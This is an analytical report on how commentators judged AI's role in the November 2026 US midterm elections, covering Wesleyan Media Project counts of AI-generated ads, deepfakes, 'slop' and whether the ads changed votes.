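# What commentators concluded about AI after the November 2026 US midterm elections

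## The November 2026 vote and the verdicts that followed

The United States held midterm elections on 3 November 2026, halfway through Donald Trump's second term. Voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 senators, and many governors, state legislators and local officials. Candidates and their allies used artificial intelligence to make advertisements on a far larger scale than in any earlier American election. AI was also a campaign issue, because voters in many places objected to the data centers that AI companies need, and the parties disagreed over how far government should regulate the industry. In the four weeks after the election, journalists, think tanks, researchers and strategists published their conclusions about both the use of AI in the campaign and the political disputes over it.

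Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The House count took weeks, and on 22 November the Associated Press (2026) could still give only a minimum, in *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*. By 5 December Democrats had won 260 seats, up from 215 two years earlier, and Republicans had won 173, with two Louisiana districts awaiting runoffs. In the Senate, Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, including seats in Texas, Mississippi and Kansas. They will hold 56 of the 100 seats, counting two independents who sit with them.

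Democratic candidates for the House won 56.3% of the national vote, about nine percentage points more than in 2024, and Republicans won 42.1%. A national swing, or a shift towards one party across the country, moves most races regardless of which ads the candidates ran. Nearly every contest that commentators cite as a lesson about AI took place during this one.

Any prediction about AI law has to account for the limits of the new Democratic majority. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson explained for Newsweek that Republicans can use the filibuster to block a final vote on most bills unless 60 senators agree to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republican senators. To override a Trump veto, Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Democrats can reject Trump's nominees and investigate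 his administration without his consent.

Trump had made the growth of the AI industry a national priority. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) listed the main measures: an AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promised faster permits and fewer regulatory obstacles, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Under the accord, companies promise internal safeguards, outside audits and board oversight, but there is no new regulator. Democrats were generally more hostile to AI and data centers, though a growing number of Republicans had also turned against them.

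### AI-generated ads, slop and deepfakes

An AI-generated ad is a political ad whose makers used AI tools to produce some or all of its images, video or sound, whether or not it is deceptive. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks US political advertising, uses roughly this definition. Gil (2026), in *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms*, described the ads in the project's October tally as created at least partly with AI. Avi Blizovsky (2026), of the Hebrew-language science site Hayadan, pointed out that the project's figures do not always separate deceptive fakes from retouched pictures, generated backgrounds or animations. Its total of 164 ads by early September is therefore not a count of deepfakes.

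An ad that uses AI can be far from deceptive, as one from North Carolina shows. Michael Lee, the Republican majority leader of the state senate, ran "Bonkers Bichler" against his Democratic opponent, Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio. The ad showed her tied in knots like a pretzel and carried a disclaimer that AI had made or altered the images, worded as a joke about "silly video clips". Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, still counted it as slop.

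"AI slop" is a disparaging term for cheap, mass-produced, low-quality AI content. Calling something slop is a judgment of taste, so nobody can count slop the way the Wesleyan researchers count ads. Wright also applied the word to a video that the filmmaker Charles Curran posted on X in May. It cast Spencer Pratt, a former reality TV star running for mayor of Los Angeles, as a Batman-like hero, and the incumbent, Karen Bass, as a villain in the Joker's face paint. The post, from Curran's own account, passed five million views, so political slop can find a large audience without a campaign paying to air it.

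A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In 2024, a deepfake phone call imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary and "save" their vote for the general election. Deepfakes circulated again in 2026. One of the candidates they depicted most often was James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate seat in Texas, according to Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

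A single item can fall under all three terms. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress in Oregon, released an AI-generated ad in which Democratic opponents laughed before a Satanic altar and chased three children. Wright called it slop. It could also count as a deepfake because it showed real people in invented events, depending on how much weight one gives to "realistically", since few viewers would have mistaken the scene for news footage.

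### The assessments in order of date

TIME, Newsweek and NPR present themselves as nonpartisan news organizations. Several of the other writers and outlets have a known political position or a settled view of the technology industry.

- 4 November: Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported for TIME that anger over data centers had helped Democrats in key races, while pro-AI super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates) had struggled to turn their money into victories.
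- 4 November: Franzen, writing for business readers at the technology trade site VentureBeat, called the result historic but saw in it no single Democratic mandate on AI.
- 4 November: Wright, at the technology news site Gizmodo and with open scorn for the Republican ads, declared the first AI slop election over and expected the slop to return in 2028.
- 5 November: Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, a newsletter post by a critic of the technology industry, named data centers, AI and "tech oligarchs" among the biggest losers.
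- 5 November: Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, told readers of the conservative Washington Examiner that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's accord into law.
- 6 November: Jennifer Huddleston and Christopher Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, drew lessons for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about AI's role in the election, its place on the ballot and in voters' decisions, and the policy debates to come.
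- 8 November: Alexander (2026), in *The United States midterms come for AI*, a futurist's newsletter on AI and higher education, judged that AI had mattered mainly as a subject of debate and much less through deepfakes.
- 13 November: Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported in Newsweek on a Republican pollster's finding that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes.
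- 13 November: Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also for Cato, saw in the standoff between a Congress keen to regulate and a president ready to veto an opening for light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and narrow new rules instead of licenses or prior approval.
- 19 November: Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, writing for the site Tech Policy Press, gave three takeaways from a meeting of researchers and policy experts, among them that election officials need more resources and better coordination to deal with AI.
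- 25 November: Javaid, for the public broadcaster NPR, concluded that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters but would probably stay, and cited Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning to use them.

NPR followed with a radio version, Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), on 27 November. It looked ahead to ads aimed at very narrow audiences and built on data that AI companies had gathered during the campaign.

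Most of these writers worked from an incomplete count. Franzen's table of Democratic gains in the Senate, published the morning after the vote, lists seven states; the results from Alaska and Mississippi came later. The experts whose views Bode and Groome summarized met at Georgetown University a few days before the election, so they could not take the result into account.

### Five questions that the verdicts run together

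Blizovsky's article appeared on 14 October, before both the Israeli election and the American vote a week after it. He separated four steps that reporting on AI and elections tends to blur: what the technology can do, whether anyone has documented its use, whether somebody coordinated the distribution, and whether the content changed how people voted. Each needs its own kind of evidence. By his account, most cases that reach the news get no further than one of the first three steps.

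Capability is the easiest to show. A language model can write thousands of versions of a message, translate them and tailor them to different groups, and other tools can copy a voice or generate a face for a fake account. Blizovsky treats this as only a warning sign, since it does not show that anyone used the tools in a particular election. In one of his examples, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the Federal Communications Commission to allow unsolicited political calls to mobile phones, in recorded or AI-generated voices, without the recipient's prior consent. The commission was still considering the request in October. Approval would let campaigns do something new, but the request is not evidence of what they have already done.

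AI use counts as documented only when there is evidence about the particular item, as there is for the New Hampshire call. Strange fingers, lips out of sync with the words or a metallic voice are not enough by themselves, because ordinary editing, compression and poor recording can cause the same flaws. Viewers can learn from a label how the makers produced the pictures, but not whether the ad is accurate.

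Evidence of coordination has to come from the behavior of the accounts that spread a message. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that investigates disinformation, identified more than 100 fictitious Instagram profiles, some with AI-made pictures. They posed as ordinary Israelis, praised the far-right politician Itamar Ben Gvir and attacked his rivals. The group also reported links between the profiles and accounts connected with his party's campaign. Blizovsky considered this an important finding but did not say who was responsible. Timing, similar wording and patterns of following can support a suspicion that a network is organized, but they do not prove who ordered or paid for it.

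Influence on votes is much harder to establish than any of these. FakeReporter also recorded a deepfake in which the Israeli commentator Ehud Yaari appeared to praise the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Copies of the video drew more than 250,000 views and 2,000 shares, and many of the people who commented thought it was real, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's vote. People sometimes share things out of mockery or anger, and voters also respond to party loyalties, the economy, security events and ordinary news. Researchers need controlled experiments, surveys repeated over time, data on behavior, or some other way to separate the effect of one message from everything else. Blizovsky noted that such evidence is still rare.

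Influence can also mean keeping people from voting. A false polling date can do this, and so perhaps can a steady stream of posts saying that all politicians are corrupt and voting is pointless. The New Hampshire call was meant to keep people away from the primary, but nobody knows how many recipients stayed home because of it.

Blizovsky's four steps all concern AI as a tool of persuasion. What voters think of AI itself is a fifth, independent question. Someone who has never seen a deepfake may still vote against a nearby data center, and someone who enjoys a campaign's AI cartoons may want strict rules for the companies whose tools made them. Alexander also distinguishes people who fear that AI will cost jobs from those who object to data centers' effects on the local environment, two groups that overlap only partly. How much AI affected anyone's choice of candidate is another separate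 question, because voters with firm opinions about AI may choose candidates based on other issues.

Several of the verdicts cover more than one of these questions. Wright makes a claim about use when he calls this the first AI slop election, about influence when he adds that the ads "clearly didn't resonate", and about opinion when he reads the Democratic sweep as a rebuttal of the AI industry. Javaid's headline makes a claim about influence. Chow, Merchant and Spicer write mainly about opinion and its political consequences, and hardly any of their claims depend on whether any AI-generated ad worked. Huddleston and Gardner give AI's role in the election its own heading, but their second heading combines the AI questions on the ballot with AI's part in voters' decisions. These can differ, since a town's residents can vote heavily against a data center and choose their member of Congress for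 other reasons.

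## How much campaign advertising was made with AI

Nearly all the figures that journalists quoted for AI in the 2026 campaign come from the Wesleyan Media Project. The political scientists Erika Franklin Fowler (Wesleyan University), Michael Franz (Bowdoin College) and Travis Ridout (Washington State University) direct it. Wright reported that by 29 October they had identified 289 AI-generated ads, which sponsors had spent $187 million to show. That was far more than in any earlier American election, but less than 3% of what advertisers spent on the midterms.

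### How the researchers count

The project published its first count on 28 May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and called it "a new line of analysis". The count includes ads that carry an AI disclaimer and ads that a news outlet or AdImpact, the company that supplies the project's advertising data, has reported as containing AI material. It also includes ads in which the project's own coders notice something that looks AI-generated, once the team has confirmed that it is.

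The coders contributed little to the May figure because they had only just started and had not caught up with the ads already on air. By 4 September, when the project released *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the list regularly included ads they had found. The researchers do not explain what evidence they need to confirm that a suspected ad used AI. This hardly matters for a fake Hillary Clinton, but with an ordinary-looking shot of a street or a crowd, it is hard to see what could settle the question except an admission by the campaign.

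The list covers broadcast television, connected television (video that reaches a TV set over the internet) and digital advertising. In the project's spending tables, "digital" means Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. Those tables also include radio, cable and satellite, but the description of the AI count does not mention them, so a radio spot with a cloned voice could easily be left out of the count.

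The $187 million is mainly the cost of showing ads that had some AI in them, not what campaigns paid for AI. The researchers take AdImpact's estimate of spending on each ad they have identified, and they count the full amount even if the ad has only one generated image. Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, described a typical case from Oklahoma. The political committee Make Oklahoma Great Again spent over $200,000 on television time for an ad in which Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor, embraces an AI-made Hillary Clinton while an AI-made Donald Trump sulks beside them. The pictures themselves may have cost almost nothing.

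The researchers call their total an undercount every time they publish it, and they are surely right. No federal rule requires a label on AI-generated ads, only 30 states require one, and most of the ads on the September list had no disclaimer. Franz said in May that the team could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race that shows Barack Obama patting the back of a Republican who is holding a pile of cash. The team misses less obvious uses. Fowler has made the same point about ads in which only the disclaimer revealed the use of AI.

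This affects which ads are on the list as well as how many. Gil noted that some campaigns use AI to make stock footage and save on production. A coder could watch such an ad without suspecting anything. Nearly half of the ads the project had found by mid-October contained deepfakes of real politicians. The share among all AI-generated ads is probably lower, because the method catches deepfakes best.

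### Four counts and the party split

The project released four counts before the election. Gil reported the third and Wright the fourth. "Republican" and "Democratic" here include allied groups as well as candidates.

| Release | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Democratic share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | not given | 18% |
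| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 11% |
| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 12% |
| 29 October | 289 | $187 million | 82% | about 90% | 13% |

The fivefold rise in ads between May and September reflects both real growth and better searching, because the coders started work during that period. There was real growth before that too. Ridout pointed out in May that 20 of the 33 ads had first run since the beginning of April. The later counts are easier to compare. In the eight weeks to 29 October, the number of ads rose by three-quarters and spending more than doubled.

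No count covers the whole campaign. The spending tables in the late October release, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), stop at 25 October, nine days before the vote. As of 24 November, the newest release on the project's list, *2026 Elections* (2026), was a study of ethics as a campaign theme, dated 30 October. Articles that give $187 million as the total for the midterms are quoting an interim figure. The AI total grew by $50 million in the two weeks between the last two releases. At that pace, the remaining days would have added about $32 million, for a total of around $220 million. This is a rough guess, because some of the $50 million may belong to older ads that the coders found late.

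Sources disagree about the Republican share of these ads. Wright attributes 82% of the ads and about $169 million of the spending to Republicans and their allies. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab that credits Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, attributes 90% "of the ads" to Republican-affiliated groups. But $169 million is 90% of $187 million, so Deck's figure is almost certainly the share of spending, mislabeled. That would fit the earlier releases, in which Republicans also had a larger share of the spending than of the ads. The most widely circulated New York Times sentence, reprinted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), correctly put Republicans at "more than 80 percent of the ads".

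Wilkins made a different mistake by assigning the remaining 20% to Democrats. The project attributed 12% of the ads to them at that point. In September, the project said the leftover ads included issue ads and ads for independent candidates.

Republican sponsors led by more in spending than in number of ads because they spent more on each ad. In the late October figures, they had about 237 ads at an average of roughly $710,000 each, while all other sponsors together had about 52 at an average of $350,000. The figures also suggest that Democrats used AI slightly more often towards the end of the campaign but spent little on it. Their count rose from about 26 ads to about 38 in the second half of October, while spending by all non-Republican sponsors rose by only about $2 million. Republicans accounted for nearly all of the $50 million increase in total spending.

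### A small share of a very large total

AI appears to have accounted for a small share of campaign advertising, although headlines described a flood and Wright complained of an "unrelenting bombardment". The Wesleyan Media Project reported on 29 October that ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion, and $187 million is about 2.7% of that. The true share may be lower, because the project's running total in May covered only races for Congress and governor. If the $7 billion has the same limits, it leaves out much other political advertising.

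Advertisers in Ohio's Senate race spent $211 million between 28 September and 25 October. That is more than all the spending on AI-generated ads that the researchers found nationwide over the whole election cycle.

The undercount probably doesn't justify the word "saturated". For AI-generated ads to reach even 10% of ad spending, sponsors would have had to spend $700 million on them, and the researchers would have had to miss nearly three-quarters of that. I would not rule that out if AI stock footage is common. But then most of the missing ads would be ones in which nobody noticed the AI, and people who complained of being bombarded are unlikely to have meant those.

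A better defense of the word "saturation" is that a national average hides differences between parties and places. Republicans ran most of these ads, so the share within Republican advertising must have been higher. If Republicans accounted for about half of the $7 billion, their share was close to 5%. By mid-October the project had found AI-generated ads in 34 states, and a voter in a place where one campaign relied on them could have seen the same deepfake many times. Local saturation is quite possible, but the national totals can't show whether it happened.

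The share also seems to have changed less during the autumn than the dollar figures suggest. By late May, AI-generated ads made up about 1% of spending, or $19.7 million out of just under $2 billion. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* has the nearest available total for September, almost $3 billion through 9 August. The $80 million spent on AI-generated ads by early September is about 2.7% of that, but the real share was lower because campaigns kept spending for nearly four weeks after 9 August. The big increase in AI's share therefore probably came between May and September, partly because of the coders. After that, AI spending grew largely because total ad spending grew.

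Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, put the share much higher, at "nearly a quarter" of all spending on midterm ads. Wilkins divided $137 million in AI ad spending by a total of $565 million, which gives 24%. That total is too low because it comes from a Wesleyan release of early March, seven months before the AI figure and before most of the primaries. By October, Senate races alone were drawing $463 million in ad spending in two weeks, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The $565 million also covers only House and Senate races, while the AI list includes ads for other offices, such as the Oklahoma ad in Wilkins's article. With a total from the same month as the AI figure, the share is roughly 2%.

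### The comparison with 2024

Fowler said in October that the project had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle. Journalists treated this as the total that campaigns had spent. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that campaigns had spent "virtually nothing" in the 2024 cycle, and Deck calculated that the 2026 figure was more than 3,000 times higher. But Fowler was describing only the spending the project had identified. The project described its AI tracking as new in May 2026, and it is unlikely that anyone examined the 2024 ads as closely.

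Other researchers who looked for AI in election advertising also found it difficult. *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes how a team searched the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives by hand for a small gray label reading "digitally created". They tried exporting the ads to search them by keyword, but the exported data did not include the labels. They found 71 examples of AI use, including some that were not paid ads, and the national press had already covered many of them. If this was the best available method, much of the less conspicuous AI use in 2024 could have gone unrecorded.

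Still, better detection cannot account for most of the jump. If it explained all of it, sponsors would have spent about $187 million on AI-generated ads in 2024 with almost none of it coming to light. Unobtrusive AI-generated stock footage could have gone unnoticed, but large numbers of televised deepfakes could not, because reporters were looking for them and opponents had every reason to point them out. By October 2026 the project had found roughly a hundred ads with deepfakes of real politicians.

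A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns and other political actors were wary of generative AI because they expected the media and the public to react badly. PolitiFact reported signs that this attitude was shifting. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, attributed some of the shift to the Trump administration, which she said had made AI imagery seem normal by using it regularly. This would also help explain why Republicans accounted for so much of the growth in AI ads.

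The increase was real and very large, but the multiple of 3,000 means little because it depends almost entirely on the tiny 2024 figure. If the researchers had missed just one AI-generated ad in 2024, with the average spending of such an ad in 2026 (about $650,000), the multiple would drop from over 3,700 to about 270. Shares of total spending are more informative. Michigan Public (2024) put ad spending in the 2024 election at more than $10 billion, so the AI-generated ads identified that year accounted for less than $5 of every $1 million spent. In 2026, they accounted for about $27,000 of every $1 million.

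### AI content that no one paid to air

The $187 million covers only ad spending, so it leaves out posts that nobody paid to promote. Charles Curran made a Batman-style video for Spencer Pratt, which Pratt reportedly reposted. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted at least 22 AI-generated ads on social media between April and mid-October, according to Gil. The total includes these only if someone bought advertising for them.

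The White House was the most prominent publisher of such material, though it was not on the ballot. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the White House's digital staff was putting out AI-generated posts that praised Trump and attacked critics, and that this set the tone for Republican campaigns. Someone who followed those accounts could have seen AI-made political images every day without seeing a single paid ad. "Saturated" may be a fair description of what that person saw, and the Wesleyan figures, which cover paid ads, are the wrong evidence for testing it.

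Paid online advertising is also hard to track. The Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025), a joint analysis with OpenSecrets and the Wesleyan Media Project, could cover only Meta, Google, Snap and X, the large platforms that publish spending data anyone can analyze. Its $1.9 billion total is therefore a minimum. People who count ads might never see an AI-generated ad that ran only on another site.

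Campaigns also used AI in ways that are not visible in the ads themselves. Republican operatives told Axios about MiroFish, a platform that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. Staff load in polls and news stories, then ask how voters might react to an event such as the end of the Iran war. Another program, EyesOver, scans social media for trends. One strategist called it "crazy accurate", though this is a customer's opinion rather than a test result. Campaigns can also use AI to predict how voters will respond to an ad before they pay to run it. If the chosen ad was filmed with real people and an ordinary camera, it would not appear in any count of AI-generated ads, nor should it under the usual definition.

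## Gizmodo's verdict of a "first AI slop election"

The Wesleyan figures are also the starting point for the most quotable verdict on the campaign. Gizmodo published Wright's article at 6:10 p.m. Eastern time on 4 November, less than a day after the last polls closed. It is a short, irritable news piece, and Wright doesn't set out premises. But there is an argument in it, which runs roughly as follows:

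1. Campaigns and their allies, most of them Republican, ran AI-generated ads on an unprecedented scale.
2. The candidates whom these ads promoted lost.
3. So the ads did not resonate with voters.
4. The Democratic sweep was also a rejection of the AI industry, and of the idea that government should leave it unregulated.
5. Republicans will use such ads again in 2028, with better tactics, unless a new law forbids them.

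The claim about scale is sound. Wright bases the claim that the industry was rejected partly on local votes against data centers, so it could be true whether or not the ads worked. But the claim that the ads failed depends on who won and lost. Wright says the ads "didn't exactly blaze a trail to victory" and gives three examples: Jonathan Lockwood in Oregon, Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles and Michael Lee in North Carolina.

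### Lockwood, Pratt and Lee

Lockwood was not on the ballot in November. He posted his video of Democrats at a Satanic altar on 11 May, while seeking the Republican nomination in Oregon's 5th Congressional District, and lost the nomination about a week later to Patti Adair, a county commissioner. *Deschutes commissioner wins Republican nod for Oregon’s 5th Congressional District* (Baumhardt, 2026) reported a partial count of 60% for Adair and 39% for Lockwood.

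Wright notes that the two politicians in the video, Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum, both won reelection, but they beat other Republicans. Lockwood lost the Republican primary to a longtime Trump supporter, so his defeat can hardly count as part of a Democratic wave. Bynum's victory can also be explained without an AI ad. In May, the Cook Political Report already rated her district "likely Democratic", and she had more than $2.2 million in the bank when Adair had raised about $300,000.

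The video may still have hurt Lockwood in the primary. VanderHart (2026) reported in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* that Facebook commenters quickly pointed out the use of AI, and one asked Lockwood to try using data instead. But a few comments are weak evidence of how primary voters as a whole reacted.

Pratt ran for a city office in a formally nonpartisan race and was eliminated in the June primary. Wright gives the timing correctly but says that Pratt lost the primary "to" Nithya Raman, a city councilmember. The top two candidates advanced to a November runoff, and Pratt came third. With 93% of the vote counted, Fox 35 Orlando's *LA mayor's race* (2026) put Karen Bass, the incumbent, at 34.3%, Raman at 28.6% and Pratt at 25.8%. Raman had trailed Pratt until the fifth day after the primary, according to WRTV's *Progressive Nithya Raman advances to November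 runoff*.

The runoff was still undecided when Wright published. Scripps News' *Los Angeles City Council member Nithya Raman ousts embattled Mayor Karen Bass* (2026) reported the next day that Raman had won. Charles Curran's video had mocked both women, showing Raman as a puppet who wanted to "move the drug addicts closer", so it is hard to draw any lesson about AI ads from her defeat of Bass.

Pratt's campaign told reporters that it had not commissioned the video, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*. Curran told The Washington Times (2026) that his four-person studio made its Pratt videos for free.

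Dan Schnur, a political scientist at Berkeley and former political consultant, told the same newspaper that the videos had fundamentally changed the race. He thought they gave Pratt's anger about crime and homelessness a "jolt" and reached people who normally ignore politics. Pratt also began to raise far more money than his rivals after Curran's studio got involved. If Schnur is right, an AI ad can resonate with many people and its candidate can still lose, a possibility that Wright's argument leaves out.

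Schnur also gave an opinion without measuring the Batman video's effect. Pratt was already a television personality, and an ad filmed at the site of his burned-down house also spread widely, so nobody can say how much of his 25.8% of the vote came from the Batman video.

Lee's ad is the only one of the three that really tests the claim, because his own campaign committee paid for it, it ran on television, and he was on the ballot in November. He lost to Jessica Bichler, 53% to 47%. Wright calls him an "incumbent Republican senator", which many readers will take to mean the US Senate, but Lee was a state senator whose district covers most of New Hanover County, around Wilmington.

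Lee had never had a safe seat, although *Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory, controversial AI ad and priorities* (Smelser, 2026) described him as a longtime incumbent, which makes his defeat sound remarkable. *Michael Lee's Two-Front War* (Billman, 2026) called it a swing district that Democrats repeatedly target, and in 2022 Lee and his challenger spent more than $3 million between them.

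Other Republicans in North Carolina also did badly. Democrats gained the Senate seat at the top of the same ballot, as Sands (2026) reported in *Democrat Roy Cooper flips North Carolina Senate seat*. Richard Hudson, who led the Republicans' national House campaign, lost his North Carolina seat. WPTF's *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn’t expect* (2026) linked the party's troubles in the state to its decision to withdraw support from its Senate candidate, Michael Whatley.

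Lee would have tied if three in every hundred voters had switched to him. The ad could have lost him that many votes, or it could have won him a few in a year when his party was losing everywhere. A column from the local public radio station, WHQR, gave a reason to suspect that it lost him votes. Published two months before the election, *Slopping Towards Bethlehem* (2026) guessed that the ad would not sway committed partisans but might put off unaffiliated voters, who make up almost half of the county's electorate. It said any negative ad carried that risk, but the AI industry's unpopularity made this one riskier.

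### Three defeats and 289 ads

Three examples are about 1% of the 289 ads the Wesleyan researchers had identified. The Lockwood and Pratt videos may not be on the list, because they circulated as social media posts. Wright doesn't explain how he chose his examples, saying only that "the examples go on and on". If half of the 289 ads had supported winners, someone looking for ads that backed losing candidates would still have had more than 140 to choose from.

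Wright could have found much stronger cases for his claim in November's US Senate races than in a city primary. In Michigan, the Republican candidate, Mike Rogers, used an AI-generated video in which he fought crime and rescued a cat. Gringlas (2026) reported his loss in *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race*. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, the NRSC, attacked Cooper with an ad that it said it had made partly with AI, and Cooper won. In Texas, Ken Paxton ran an ad with a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, and lost.

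Even a long list of such cases would prove little, because AI use was correlated with party. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted a year before the vote that one political side would do most of the AI work in the campaign, and Republican sponsors did pay for 82% of the ads. Republicans lost nine Senate seats, so any technique used mainly by Republicans would have a bad record that year, even if it had no effect on the results.

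Press coverage has concentrated on the losers, and they are hard to compare with winners because few, if any, documented November winners ran AI-generated ads. Some winners almost certainly did, since Democrats and their allies sponsored about 38 of the 289 ads in an election that Democrats won by a wide margin, and Republicans still took 173 House seats. Wright says Republicans "weren't the only ones" to release such ads but gives no Democratic example, so readers can't tell how the Democrats who used AI fared.

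Some candidates who used AI did win their primaries. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that the Republicans Paxton and John Cornyn and the Democrat Jasmine Crockett all used AI to some extent in the Texas Senate primaries. Paxton won the Republican nomination, and Crockett lost the Democratic one to Talarico. In the Republican primary for Kentucky's 4th District, both sides used AI heavily, so the winning side was certain to have used it. These results show that a candidate could use AI and win, but not that AI helped anyone.

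The WHQR columnist recalled an AI-generated ad from 2024 against Mark Robinson, the losing Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina. The columnist called the graphics "horrible" but judged the ad fairly effective because it relied on inflammatory things Robinson had really said.

Three weeks later, Javaid reached much the same verdict on the ads as Wright. Their verdict may well be correct, but lists of winners and losers can't establish it, because an effective ad may only reduce the size of a defeat.

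The unpopularity of the ads is evidence that voters rejected the AI industry only if they blamed the industry for the ads. Some people did connect the two. Bichler accused Lee of choosing "to support data centers powering AI use" over Wilmington's film crews. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that distrust of AI was the one thing left and right seemed to agree on.

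Lee is a poor example of the belief Wright attributes to the political right, that AI should be "completely devoid of regulation". He had co-sponsored a state bill to require disclosures on AI-generated campaign ads. The bill died in the North Carolina House, and he told WHQR that the state needs a law against deceptive uses of AI. Voters in his district could therefore support both Lee and AI regulation.

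### In what sense it was the first

Wright's claim of a "first" is about scale, since he also mentions earlier AI propaganda. His example is "What if?", an ad that the Republican National Committee released ahead of the 2024 election, with scenes of migrants overwhelming the border and crime forcing San Francisco to shut down.

The 2024 election "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), because experts expected generative AI to flood voters with deepfakes. By that December, *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) had explained why AI did not define the campaign. The American Prospect (2026) also recalled that officials and technology companies had prepared for an "AI apocalypse" that never arrived. Fakes were easier to spot then. Complaints about quality also predate Wright's headline. In its coverage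 of the 2024 election, the technology newsletter Platformer wrote that "no one likes AI slop".

News outlets also applied such labels to different elections during 2026. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) predicted that the midterms would be the first cycle in which deepfakes played a significant role. In August, Axios' *We're headed toward the first true AI election* (2026) carried an illustration of a 2028 campaign button. By September, Axios was welcoming readers to "the AI election" already under way.

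The disagreement is partly about what counts as an AI election. Tuquero described 2024 as the first election with wide public access to AI image, audio and video generators, which would make 2026 the second. By the amount sponsors spent to show AI-generated ads, 2026 was easily the first in the United States. If an AI election is one in which AI decided who won, there hasn't been one yet, judging by Wright's conclusion that the ads fell flat.

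### What "slop" leaves out

Wright uses "AI slop ads" and "AI-generated ads" almost interchangeably, and so treats the Wesleyan researchers' count of ads made with AI as a count of bad ads, but the researchers don't rate the ads' quality.

The label "slop" fits Curran's Batman video least well, although Gizmodo illustrated its article with a picture from it. VanderHart called the Pratt videos "slickly produced", and Jeb Bush, the former Republican governor of Florida, called the Batman video "maybe the best political ad of the year". Curran says each video takes three to nine hours to make, and he applies the word "slop" to what Hollywood studios produce.

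Opinions about quality may also depend on party, because people who already dislike Republicans have an extra reason to find their cartoons ugly. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* set out to explain why the right had embraced "terrible AI-generated imagery", and called the use of AI a surprising marker of partisan identity.

Whether an ad is slop also has little to do with whether it deceives anyone. Lee defended "Bonkers Bichler" by saying that it "does not deceive anyone", since no human body can twist like that. He was right about the pictures, but the voice-over said that groups who would defund the police supported Bichler's campaign, and the ad cited the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization. When WHQR asked for evidence, Lee supplied a screenshot of a web search. The columnist found nothing else to connect Bichler with the group and concluded that the claim, which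 any campaign could have written without AI, was probably false.

Axios reported that Paxton's ad against Talarico showed an AI-generated Talarico delivering remarks based on things the real one had said, but with some wording altered and some context missing. Better production would make an ad like that less sloppy but more misleading.

Wright expects the makers of AI-generated ads to improve by 2028. He still calls the future ads slop, though an ad that voters enjoy, or don't recognize as AI, would no longer deserve the name. Curran thinks the technical side is probably the easiest part of making the ads, and the hard part is finding filmmakers who understand both storytelling and politics. He doubts that established political consultants will manage it. Schnur is more confident that capable operatives in both parties spent the spring watching and learning. Wright expects the next round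 to come from Trump and the Republicans, but Curran told The Washington Times that he had heard from "the entire spectrum" of politics, and declined to name anyone.

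## Whether AI-generated ads changed votes

NPR was the most direct, concluding that the ads had not swayed voters. The Republican strategists whom Javaid cited explained this by saying that campaigns were still learning. That explanation is convenient for them, since their side had paid for most of these ads, but it is also plausible, because most sponsors had started only that spring or later.

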